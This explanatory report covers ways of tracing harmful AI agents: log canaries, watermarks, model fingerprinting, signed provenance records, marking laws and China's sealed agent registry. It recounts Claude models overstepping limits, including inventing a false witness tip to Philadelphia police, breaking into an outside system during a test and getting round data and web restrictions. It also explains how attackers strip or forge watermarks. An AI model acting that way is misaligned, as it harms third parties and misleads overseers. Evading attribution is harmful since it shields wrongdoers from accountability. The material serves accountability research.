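### Results when nobody tries to evade the search

In the experiments, exact-text canaries worked almost perfectly once they reached the model. Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they planted in a server's response to a hacking agent. Canaries on web pages were less reliable, because an agent's software often strips a page down before passing it to the model. The paper gives results for the best performers out of 30 canaries, and these got through more than 60% of the time when a language model did the stripping.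 An investigator can make a canary more likely to get through by putting it in a filename or visible text, which software is less likely to remove than hidden page data.

The table gives the results for meaning-based canaries with five planted properties. Recovery is the share of marked examples that the search found.

| Setting | Properties required for a match | Recovery | False positive rate | Unmarked examples tested |
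|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

A provider could choose different thresholds. Requiring all five properties on a web page would cut the false positive rate from 10.6% to 2.0%, but recovery would fall to 86.3%. Planting nine properties in a conversation and requiring four to match raised recovery to 99.4%. With nine planted and five required, a search for a different set of properties matched only 1.9% of the time, so two police forces could probably run searches at once without often finding each other's targets.

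Even with a low false positive rate, the provider would have to rule out unrelated conversations. If 10,000 conversations were active in the window, a rate of 1.5% would put about 150 unrelated ones on the list. If police could still reach the agent, they might repeat the process with newly drawn properties and keep only the accounts that matched both times. That would leave about two unrelated accounts if the errors were independent, but a customer whose conversations contain many of the 30 properties could well match twice.

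The data also differ from what a provider would have to search. The conversations are synthetic. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, wrote 200,000 of them on everyday topics, each with six messages from a person and six from an agent. To plant the canaries, a language model rewrote one of the person's messages for each property, so five properties could change five of the six messages the agent received. Police posing as a victim could do that, but an office agent might read hundreds of emails in a session, and a canary in just one of them would probably be harder to detect.

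For the web experiment, Chocron and colleagues marked 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. These were individual documents, but a working agent's log would mix each page with instructions, earlier pages and the agent's own notes.

In the hacking experiment, an actual agent running on the small Qwen 3.5-9B model attempted 15 purpose-built security challenges. The 3.6% false positive rate comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so it represents about five sessions. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1.5% to 8%.

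In both the web and the hacking experiments, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones. Chocron and colleagues did not test examples of equal length, and they acknowledge that the extra text may have helped the classifier reach its high recovery rates. Length could also be a problem in real use. An agent that works all day reads far more than any agent in these tests, so more of the chosen properties are likely to turn up by chance.

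The researchers also did not try the method on a real provider's logs. This matters less for exact-text canaries, because a long random identifier is just as distinctive among a billion sessions as among a thousand. The false positive rates for meaning-based canaries could change a great deal with real customers, and only a provider can measure that change.

### Can the method trace an act that is already over?

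"After the fact" is slightly misleading for planted canaries, because someone has to plant the canary before the agent reads it. A victim who discovers a fraud after the last message has arrived is too late to plant one.

Chocron and colleagues define an exact-text canary as any sufficiently long piece of the agent's input that is unique within the search window, so nobody needs to have planted it deliberately. Someone who exchanged 40 messages with a scam agent has probably written several sentences that no one else wrote that day, and the agent's software would normally have passed them to the model to get a reply. If the victim still has the messages and the provider still has its logs, an investigator can search the logs for those sentences.

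Websites could do something similar. Their servers routinely generate order numbers, session codes and other unique values, and may record which visitor received each one and when. The company that the price-monitoring agent overwhelmed could look up the values it sent to that visitor and ask providers to search their logs for them. An order number in the visible text is more likely to turn up than a code in a cookie or a page header, which the agent's software may discard before the model sees it.

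A provider could also search its logs for the text of a message the agent posted. The protocol covers only the model's input, but providers' logs contain its output too. This search can work when the agent posts a message exactly as the model wrote it, but it would miss one that the agent's software had edited before sending.

Chocron and colleagues did not test these retrospective searches separately, and their results for meaning-based canaries do not apply to them, because the false positive rates depend on drawing the properties at random. An investigator who picks five striking features from an old scam conversation is not drawing at random, and may pick features that most scam conversations share. The provider may also have deleted the data the classifier needs. One version of the classifier works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, which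 the proposal would keep only in a short-lived cache.

Without distinctive text or surviving logs, investigators have to reach the agent again to plant a signal. They might be able to if a scam operation is still answering calls or an agent keeps harassing the same person. An agent that broke into one system, copied a file and shut down will not return to read a canary. Planted signals are therefore most useful against long campaigns, and investigators can trace a single completed act only through what the victim and the provider kept.

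### How long tracing has taken in practice

Two accounts from Anthropic show what a provider can find in its own records. Neither inquiry involved a canary or began with a victim's report.

The earlier report, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes a group that the company detected in mid-September 2025 using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group had built a system that divided each attack into small technical tasks, most of which looked harmless on their own. Its members also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. The deception worked for a while, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

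Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data, which is a reason to think such investigations will get faster.

The ten days began when Anthropic detected the campaign, so the time from the first attack to a full understanding was longer. Anthropic gives no start date, but MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attackers' methods, dates the campaign to September 2025. If that is right, Anthropic noticed it within about two weeks.

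The provider's logs contained evidence that no victim could have collected. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at important decisions. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing an attack, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Anyone deciding who was responsible for an intrusion would want to know that a person had approved it.

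The investigation identified the accounts and gave the people using them a label, GTG-1002. Anthropic calls them a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report names no individual and does not explain how the company linked the accounts to the Chinese government. MITRE more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus". Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude. If the group used another company's model for part of the work, the evidence would be in that company's logs.

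The other account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes Claude running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting round restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, but Philadelphia's police department identified itself the same day.

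At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the department's website for unsolved murders, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms. The model invented a witness account, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

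Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The department, which had not known until then that it had received the tip, called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, once notified, officers found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam.

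Identifying who was responsible took almost no time once someone had read the transcript, because the test was Anthropic's own, so almost all of the delay came before that. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) explains that Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and leaving "lower-risk" ones like this until last. The company says it informed the police as soon as it finished its technical review. But according to the police, it had shut down the test on the day it found the tip, so it could presumably have warned them sooner.

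The police had the full text of the tip and the time to the minute. If they had suspected an AI agent and asked Anthropic to search its logs for that text, Anthropic could probably have found the session quickly. But they had no reason to ask, because the tip was anonymous, vague and in a spam folder, and nothing showed that an AI agent had written it. Tracing after the fact cannot begin until somebody notices an incident, which is a real weakness. With an agent ID attached to the form, the police might have known on the first night that the tip came from an AI agent, assuming that Anthropic had registered its test agents and the website could accept the ID.

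Slow tracing can also let a fault recur. Novaknown, drawing on other news outlets, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. None went any further. If someone had traced the May application promptly, Anthropic might have prevented the other 19.

An earlier incident took even longer to discover. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for similar incidents and found three others, but the scan missed the batch containing this one. SecurityWeek reports that the company found that batch in August, about seven months after the intrusion, while gathering material for the evaluation group METR.

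Anthropic eventually scanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A provider can evidently search very large numbers of records, but the missed batch shows that someone first has to make sure the search includes all the relevant ones.

In these cases, the logs were detailed, survived for months, and let staff reconstruct what had happened, which supports part of the argument for provider logs. The cases do not show that a provider can start with a stranger's complaint and find the right customer, which is the purpose of the canary protocol. In both Philadelphia and the Hugging Face intrusion, the company searching the logs was also the operator. Chocron and colleagues assume that providers carry out requests honestly, and do not analyze dishonest or compromised ones. That assumption is harder to accept when the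 provider may be looking for its own agent rather than a customer's.

### Whether investigators could keep up

Chocron and colleagues concede that existing methods are good enough for individual incidents, since investigators can already combine a platform's records, network logs, payment trails and court orders to find an operator. They object, however, that each inquiry crosses several organisations, each with its own permissions and delays, and that agents will cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

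The researchers cite the reporting of software vulnerabilities as evidence. Submissions to the main public catalogue rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which adds technical details to the entries, processed nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year. Its backlog still grew, and it has had to start prioritising entries by risk. The researchers also cite a forecast by Gartner, a market research company, that 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025.

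Neither figure measures the problem directly. One counts software flaws rather than agent incidents, and the other, Gartner's forecast, predicts how many business applications will include agents, not how often those agents will do harm. Nobody has shown how many incidents currently go untraced because investigators are too busy. Still, a process that took specialists ten days in the espionage case seems unlikely to handle thousands of small complaints a week.

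The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) describes a closed-door workshop where lawyers, former officials and researchers warned of a growing "traceability crisis". Current logging practices rest on the assumption that an identifiable person is behind each action, but agents now work across many tools and organisations. The participants thought that probabilistic attribution, which gives likely sources instead of certain ones, might eventually become essential. The ranked list in the canary protocol is an example. They also wanted credible identity markers that travel with an agent, so they did not endorse tracing alone.

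The protocol would speed up one part of an investigation, the search for the session. Chocron and colleagues tested exact-text search on collections of 2,000 to 13,000 web documents and found that search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. A provider can split such a search across many machines, and the time window excludes most of the log. A meaning-based search takes more computation because a classifier has to examine every session in the window, although providers already run similar classifiers to detect misuse.

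Someone would still have to notice the harm, decide that an agent probably caused it, persuade an authorised body to act and review the matches. The victim often won't know which provider to ask, so the request may have to go to all of them. With a meaning-based canary, each additional provider adds more false matches.

Exact-text canaries have a better chance of keeping up with many incidents. A website could put a fresh reference code in the visible text of every page it serves, so that each visit would leave something to search for. A complaint about a runaway agent could then consist of a code and a time, and software could do most of the processing. The codes would also solve much of the problem of tracing acts that are already over. Deliberate attackers could strip them out, however. Investigators would then need the slower meaning-based method, which they would have to save for serious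 cases, much as the vulnerability catalogue now puts the riskiest flaws first.

Tracing incidents through provider logs would take some preparation. Chocron and colleagues assume that the body making a request already has an authenticated relationship with the provider, and that someone can audit it. A small police force is unlikely to set up such a relationship with every company that hosts models, so a national agency would probably have to send requests on its behalf.

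## What an output alone reveals about its source

A provider can search its logs only if somebody asks it to, and victims often don't know which provider to ask. Investigators may have only a forged photograph, a cloned voice on an answering machine or a threatening letter. They can test the content for a watermark, compare it with the typical output of known models, or read a signed record attached to the file. If one of these methods identifies the provider, investigators can ask it to search its logs for the account that produced the content.

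### How a text watermark works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. In a well-known watermarking scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software influences that choice:

1. It uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
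2. It makes the green tokens slightly more likely. If only one word makes sense, the model will still choose it, whatever its colour.
3. It draws up new lists for the next token, so a word that is green in one place may be red in another.

Someone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. In an unmarked text of *T* tokens, where a fraction *γ* of the vocabulary is green, about *γT* tokens should be green by chance. The test score, *z*, measures how far the actual count, *G*, exceeds that number, in standard deviations:

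*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Suppose the threatening letter is 200 tokens long, or about 150 words, and half the vocabulary is green. An unmarked letter would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If this one has 130, its score is 4.2, and about one unmarked letter in 90,000 would score that high. A letter half as long with the same share of green tokens would score 3.0, which about one unmarked letter in 740 would reach.

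These odds assume that each token is an independent draw, which is not quite true of real writing, so a provider should also measure the false positive rate on human text. Even if the odds were exact, a platform that tested a million unmarked posts at the 4.2 threshold would flag about 11 of them.

Anthropic uses a different method for Claude, a version of the SynthID-Text watermark that Google DeepMind published in 2024, according to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Normally a random number determines whether the model writes "overcast" or "grey". With the watermark, a key and the preceding few words determine it. The model doesn't favour either word overall, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a passage fit the pattern it produces.

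Both methods need places where the model has a real choice. Factual passages and computer code have fewer of these, and a text in which Claude only corrects the punctuation has hardly any. But when Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark even though somebody else wrote the original.

Investigators also need the right detector. A detector that uses Claude's key can't identify text from another company's model, so they may have to try several providers. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company's detector is in private preview, and that regulators and law enforcement are among those eligible to use it. OpenAI began extending its marking to text in the EU in October 2026, but according to a guide from the company Vappingo, its text watermark is off by default for customers who use its models through an API, the interface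 that other software connects to. Many agents reach their models this way, so their messages may carry no mark.

Rewording the text can also defeat a watermark. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta et al., 2026) studies an attacker who reads a watermark's published design before choosing an attack. The attacker rewords the text if the watermark's pattern is hard to learn, and forges the pattern if it would survive rewording. Every existing watermark compared in the paper failed against this attacker.

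Their own design, KeyedLex, takes its key from the grammar of the previous sentence, which rewording changes relatively little. Rewording removed about half of KeyedLex's signal and two thirds of the best alternative's. If the letter's score of 4.2 fell by half, about one unmarked letter in 60 would score as high, and if it fell by two thirds, one in 13 would. Either score would be a weak basis for accusing a provider.

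### Recognising a model by its writing

A text without a watermark may still show which company's model wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. They then gave five leading models one text at a time and asked them to name its source, without web access or a list of candidates.

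The three best detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, named the right developer for 97.5% to 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their explanations mentioned habits such as GPT's hedged claims, Claude's dry wit and Gemini's invented quotations. They did much worse on texts from the other eight developers, where even Fable 5.2 was right only 35% of the time.

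Identifying the exact model was harder still. Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 10.7%, and it correctly identified only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. The detectors tended to name an older model from the same developer. An investigator could therefore learn which company to contact, but probably not which of its models produced the text.

Detectors may get even the company wrong. The three detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues think this is consistent with reports that both developers trained models on Claude's output, a practice known as distillation. In a batch with equal numbers of Claude and Kimi K3 texts, nearly half of those that a detector labelled "Claude" would come from Kimi K3, so the 98% figure is not the chance that an answer of "Claude" is correct.

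It is easier to establish that a machine wrote the text. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written documents as AI prose, a false positive rate of 0.01%, and caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts.

Frontier models can sometimes also identify a text's human author. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewers behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. But its accuracy drops when an AI wrote the text, so writing style is unlikely to identify the person who prompted the model.

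Paraphrasing weakens these fingerprints without removing them. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave 799 prompts to eight models from different families and trained a classifier to tell their answers apart. Its accuracy was 81% on the original answers and 72% after another language model had paraphrased them in full, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was still 56% when the researchers also trimmed the beginnings and endings and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation.

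Short or constrained texts are harder to attribute. With only 50 words of the most heavily altered text, accuracy fell to 22–27%. In a separate test on unaltered answers, using prompts from a source absent from the training data, the classifier identified 95% of arguments and advice but only 36% of answers to rewriting tasks. A scam agent that rewrites the same template for every victim might therefore be hard to recognise.

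A classifier will name the wrong model if the true source isn't on its list of candidates, and Modarres and colleagues acknowledge that a real text may come from an unknown model. New model versions also make the source harder to identify. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) proposes a method that was right 74% of the time when both the subject matter and the model version differed from its training examples, nine percentage points better than the strongest alternative.

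### Questioning a model that still answers

If the agent that sent the letter still replies to messages, investigators can ask it questions and compare its answers with those of known models. According to *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), an earlier tool called LLMmap can identify 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from their answers to eight prepared questions.

Models are harder to identify outside the laboratory, because an operator's instructions can change how they answer. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested 12 models under 18 sets of instructions, with 27 candidates to choose from. LLMmap identified the right model only 36.6% of the time when its reference answers came from a single general set of instructions. Its fixed questions also stand out on a service with a specific purpose, and a commercial filter rejected them as off topic in 133 of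 144 cases.

AdaptPrint instead writes questions that suit the service, then makes three comparisons:

1. It puts the same questions to every candidate and compares the answers.
2. It gives each candidate the beginning of the unknown model's answer and checks whose continuation most resembles the rest.
3. It shows the candidates the conversation so far, asks them and the unknown model a follow-up question, and compares the replies.

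The candidate with the highest total similarity was the correct model in about 174 of 216 cases (80.6%). An investigator who relied on the top match would have named the wrong model in the other 42. The correct model was among the top five candidates 92.1% of the time, so the method is better at narrowing the list of candidates than at choosing between them.

Fine-tuning also complicates tracing, since it can change a model's writing enough for a classifier to tell the new version from the original. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, therefore tested whether one model derives from another by sending both random prompts and counting how often their answers begin with the same token. They conclude that it does if the suspect model agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with unrelated models.

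Tests of whether one model was derived from another found 80% to 90% of the actual derivations in two collections totaling more than 600 models, and 90% to 95% of the derivations they reported were real. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the main experiments assumed that nobody was disguising a model's origin. A positive result leads to the developer of the original model, not to whoever fine-tuned the copy or is running it.

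### Signed records attached to files

Images, audio and video can carry more explicit evidence. Many companies use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, which works roughly as follows:

1. The software that makes the file writes a record of how it did so. It also calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's contents.
2. The provider signs the record and the hash with its private key, and the software attaches them to the file.
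3. A checking tool verifies the signature and recalculates the hash. If someone has altered the picture since the provider signed it, the two hashes will not match.

A valid signature is strong evidence, but the record may be gone by the time a victim receives the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploading, resizing or converting a file can remove or break the record. A screenshot also loses it, because it is a new file. These are ordinary actions, so the record can be lost even when nobody intends to hide anything. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how many files keep their records after people share them.

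OpenAI therefore adds a SynthID watermark to images and supported audio. The watermark is a hidden pattern in the pixels or sound, so it can survive a screenshot or a change of format. It carries less information than the signed record, but it can still show that the file came from OpenAI. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs and NVIDIA among Google's other SynthID partners.

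OpenAI's public checker looks for both signals. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because a file can lose the signals or may come from a product that never added them. Even a positive result "does not identify who created the content", according to the company's help pages.

### Forged marks and innocent providers

A false match can direct an investigation at a provider that had nothing to do with the harm, and some attackers may want that. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes two ways to cause a false match. An attacker can work out the green and red lists from a model's output and then write a new text with plenty of green words. Or the attacker can change a few words in a genuine watermarked text, which is known as piggyback spoofing.

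The letter shows why piggyback spoofing works. Suppose the original was a harmless 200-token message with 130 green tokens, and an attacker turned it into a threat by replacing three tokens. Each replacement can change the colour of that token and the next. Even if the attacker lost six green tokens, the score would fall only from 4.2 to 3.4, and about one unmarked letter in 2,900 would score that high. The test would correctly show that the model wrote most of the words, but the attacker would have made the letter a threat.

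False attribution is hard to prevent because a watermark that survives an honest editor's changes will often survive a malicious editor's too. *DualGuard* (2025) gives an example in which an attacker inserted harmful content into watermarked text from a Llama model, and the watermark test attributed that content to the model. The paper proposes a second watermark signal to help providers distinguish the model's own output from altered text.

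Anthropic's marks show that Claude processed some content, but Claude may only have translated a text or converted a file. An attacker could therefore write a defamatory article, have Claude translate it and publish the translation with a genuine watermark, without forging anything.

A provider that is wrongly accused could search its logs for the passage. If it finds the original message or the translation request, it can show what the model produced. Finding nothing helps only if the logs go back far enough.

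### Marks that identify the account

A provider could build a watermark that can be traced to a particular customer. It could give every account its own key, or it could encode an account number in the pattern, with different parts of the text carrying different binary digits. Twenty digits are enough for about a million accounts, and thirty for about a billion.

Giving each account a separate key would require longer texts. If a provider tested the 200-token letter against a million keys and accepted any score of 4.2 or more, about 11 accounts would match by chance. To reduce the risk of any false match to one in a thousand, the provider would need to raise the threshold to about 6.0. A letter with the same share of green tokens would have to be 400 tokens long to reach that score.

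The provider would have to apply the right key to every request, including those that arrive through cloud partners, and keep a secure table linking keys to accounts. It would also have to verify its customers' identities for the mark to lead to a person. The provider could then delete customers' conversations and still trace a text years later, which is impossible when the only link is a log of what the model wrote.

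But a forged mark would then implicate a customer instead of a company. The account might also belong to an intermediary, as with a log search. Anyone with access to the detector could also connect texts that a customer had published under different names.

Anthropic says its current watermark contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, and InfoQ (2026) likewise reports that it does not encode customer identity. Instead of encoding identity, a provider could put a random serial number, which only it could look up, in the file's signed record. Investigators could then trace the file only if both its signed record and the provider's matching record survived.

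### What the law requires providers to mark

The EU, China and California all require providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read.

| Place | In force since | Content covered | What the hidden mark must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market | Text, images, audio and video | A machine-readable sign that AI generated or altered the content |
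| China | September 1, 2025 | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | The provider's name or code and a content number, in the file's metadata |
| California | August 2, 2026 | Images, audio and video from systems with more than a million monthly users | The provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier |

The EU's duty comes from Article 50(2) of its AI Act. The grace period for providers of older systems ended on December 2 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A provider that fails to comply faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

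In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical steps for meeting the duty. Around 190 organisations have signed it, including Anthropic and Google. Very short texts are a known difficulty. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the code's drafters discussed a length threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens. Many fraudulent text messages are shorter than that.

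Article 50(2) does not require the mark to identify the user. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) lists logging as one of five methods for marking and detecting text, along with watermarks, structural marks, metadata and AI-text detectors. If the logs record accounts, the provider could use them to trace a text to a customer, but that link would be in the provider's records, not in the mark.

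China's labelling measures come closer to identifying the user. The hidden metadata they require contains only the provider's identity and a content number, but separate rules on synthetic content, in force since 2023, require providers to verify their users' real identities. The measures also require a visible label. A provider may omit it at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the content, but must then keep logs that include the recipient's details for at least six months. An investigator who finds the metadata intact could take the content number to the provider and might obtain a verified name.

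CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, calls California's law "very similar" to the EU's, but the California law doesn't cover text. It also requires providers to offer a free public detection tool, which must not reveal personal information from a file's provenance data. A member of the public could learn which company's system made a forged photograph, and when. To find out who requested it, investigators would have to take the photograph's unique identifier to the provider, but the law doesn't require the provider to link that identifier to an account.

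## The case for a register sealed until a legal order

Most ways of identifying the person behind an agent leave that person's name with a business. China's rules on synthetic content, for instance, require a company to have verified a customer's identity before its system produces a forged photograph for them. With a sealed register, a shop or telephone company that receives an agent's credential learns only that a verified person is behind the agent, and the registrar reveals the name only under a legal order. Car number plates work similarly, since anyone can read one but usually needs an authority's help to find the owner.

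*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this approach. It describes a national system that Chinese state bodies have built for AI agents. The lead author, Yifan He, runs Red Date Technology, which helped to develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture that operates it. The co-authors work for state bodies that take part in the system. The paper discloses these interests and is frank about the design's weaknesses, but outsiders cannot inspect the system and must rely on the paper's description.

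### Why the law needs a path to a definite person

He and colleagues compare four ways to hold an agent accountable. Operators or the public can watch what it does, other parties can check its reputation, engineers can restrict it in advance, or the law can trace a harmful act to a person. They argue that only tracing "carries legal force". Someone who sees everything an anonymous agent does can still have nobody to sue. Damage to an agent's reputation doesn't compensate the people it harmed, and no set of restrictions prevents every harmful act.

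They therefore want a dependable way to trace an agent's act to what they call a "definite legal principal", meaning one particular person or organisation rather than a probable match. It has to work whenever an authority lawfully invokes it, and nobody should be able to use it without legal process. The ranked list from a canary search would not be definite enough, although it could lead investigators to an account with a definite owner.

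The claim is slightly too strong. A surety bond of the kind Werbach proposes could pay a victim without anyone learning who owned the agent, and a hosting company can shut down an agent without identifying its owner. But the bond may be too small to cover the loss, and neither remedy lets a court punish a fraudster or order them to stop.

The person a trace identifies may also not be the culprit. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, the trace will correctly identify an owner who meant no harm. A trace can end at a straw principal, someone who registered an agent for another person to direct. He et al. accept that finding the culprit from the registered person may take ordinary detective work.

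### How China's system separates the name from the agent

Two state bodies each hold half of the link between a person and an agent. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, knows who the person is. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the country's economic planning agency, knows which agents belong to the same person but not that person's name. Registration and everyday use work as follows:

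1. The person opens SIC's app, which passes them to the ministry's online identity service. The service verifies their legal identity, partly through a face scan. It does this once per person, however many agents they register later.
2. The service sends SIC a confirmation and a *pairwise reference*, a number that always stands for this person in the ministry's dealings with SIC. Any other organisation would receive a different number for the same person, so organisations cannot match their records by comparing numbers. SIC then gives the person a digital identifier without learning their name.
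3. The person installs a connector from SIC on the computer, phone or cloud account where their agent runs. The agent has its own key pair, and SIC issues a credential that ties its public key to the person's identifier. Another agent with its own connector needs a new credential but no new face scan. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address.
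4. When the agent calls a service that demands accountability, its software uses the credential to generate a fresh proof for that call. The proof shows that a verified person is behind the agent without revealing who. The service checks the proof and keeps it.

Suppose a wholesaler ships goods to a fraudster whose agent placed the order. The wholesaler gives the police the proof that came with the order, which identifies the agent. The legal authority handling the case orders SIC to surrender the pairwise reference for that agent, then orders the ministry to say whose reference it is. Only that authority can connect the agent to the name, because SIC never learns the name and the ministry never learns which agent the case is about.

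The table shows what each body holds before any trace.

| Body | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Pairwise reference and true identity | The person's agents and SIC identifier |
| SIC | Pairwise reference, SIC identifier, and each agent's public key and address | True identity |
| CNNIC | Each agent's address, network location and public key | Any link to a person |
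| A service the agent calls | Proofs showing which agent called and when | Pairwise reference, SIC identifier and true identity |

A state office that manages company registrations, rather than the ministry, verifies organisations. The clinic with the booking agent would register this way. He and his colleagues concentrate on individuals because organisations' identities are mostly public already.

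Splitting the records between SIC and the ministry matters more when something goes wrong inside one of them, since a single database with strict access rules would also hide names from the wholesaler. A thief or curious employee who got into SIC's records would find agents grouped by unnamed owner, while one who got into the ministry's would find names and reference numbers but no agents.

Commercial registration usually lacks this protection. According to *Register your first agent*, Alibaba Cloud requires at least one registrant to complete identity verification before a customer can register an agent, so the company that issues the agent's certificate can presumably also find out who registered it. Credit cards, which Arbel and colleagues use as a comparison, lack the protection too, because the bank knows both the card number and the customer.

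The ministry built its half, the identity service, to let people prove who they are online without handing over their details, and did not design it for agents. The ministry's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), the rules that govern the service, provide for a "network number" that corresponds to a person's identity without containing it in readable form. TechNode's *China rolls out national online ID card platform* (2025) reported more than 16 million downloads of the app at the launch that July. Most of the people who downloaded it probably had no agent to register.

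Critics of the identity service doubt that it does much for privacy. Companies are not allowed to collect identity information from people who use the service unless the law requires it, according to NCHRD's *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025). But the same source quotes Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, as saying "they're just switching the holder of data" from private companies to the government. The agent system has the same problem, because the ministry still holds every individual's name.

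Yifan He faced similar worries in 2023 at the launch of RealDID, an identity scheme for people. The South China Morning Post's *Blockchain-managed IDs arrive in China with new government-backed scheme* reports his answer that authenticating people is necessarily a government function. That explains why a government should check someone's documents, but not why it should be able to look up the owner of every registered agent.

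### How much of an agent's activity a trace can reach

A trace can start only from an act that left evidence of which agent did it. He et al. describe settings in which an agent could present no proof, one per session, one per call, or a signature on every message. Their system uses one proof per call, at services that demand it. More frequent proofs tie more acts to the agent, but they also give each service a longer history of what the agent has done. They also make revocation faster, because a service will reject a cancelled credential at the next call.

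Agents like those in the Hugging Face intrusion would present no proof, and He and colleagues concede that investigators would then need conventional evidence to link the act to an agent.

Even a genuine proof may not show which agent acted, because sub-agents that share their parent's connector also share its key, so their signatures look identical. Investigators can still find the owner. But if the owner says that a malfunctioning sub-agent caused the damage, investigators will need the operator's own logs to check. The separate tokens that Arbel and colleagues propose for sub-agents would preserve the information about which agent acted.

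Registration is also voluntary, since no Chinese law currently requires people to register their agents through the system. The pressure to register depends on how many services require a proof. People who fail the face scan cannot register, and face recognition fails some demographic groups more often than others, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the seal cannot prevent

The seal keeps out businesses but not the state. Both agencies belong to the same government, and according to He and colleagues, Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both. Only law and procedure guard against an improper trace, because no technical control would block the request. The separation may be even weaker in an ordinary criminal case, because the Ministry of Public Security runs the police and only SIC's half of the link lies outside that ministry.

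Each agency may keep a log of its own step. SIC's log would show which agent's reference it surrendered, when, and on what legal authority, while the ministry's would show which reference it resolved. But no court or auditor can currently combine the logs to review a whole trace, because that would put both halves of the link in one place. An auditor with SIC's log could check whether each request cited a legal basis, but not whose name it led to. He and colleagues suggest an oversight body with the power to demand and compare both logs. Until one exists, the logs are a weaker deterrent than they might seem.

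Nobody notifies the person whose name a trace reveals. SIC only handed over a number and the ministry only looked one up, so neither agency knows that the authority has identified someone. Only the authority could tell the person, and it is not required to. An innocent owner might therefore never get the chance to object unless a prosecution follows.

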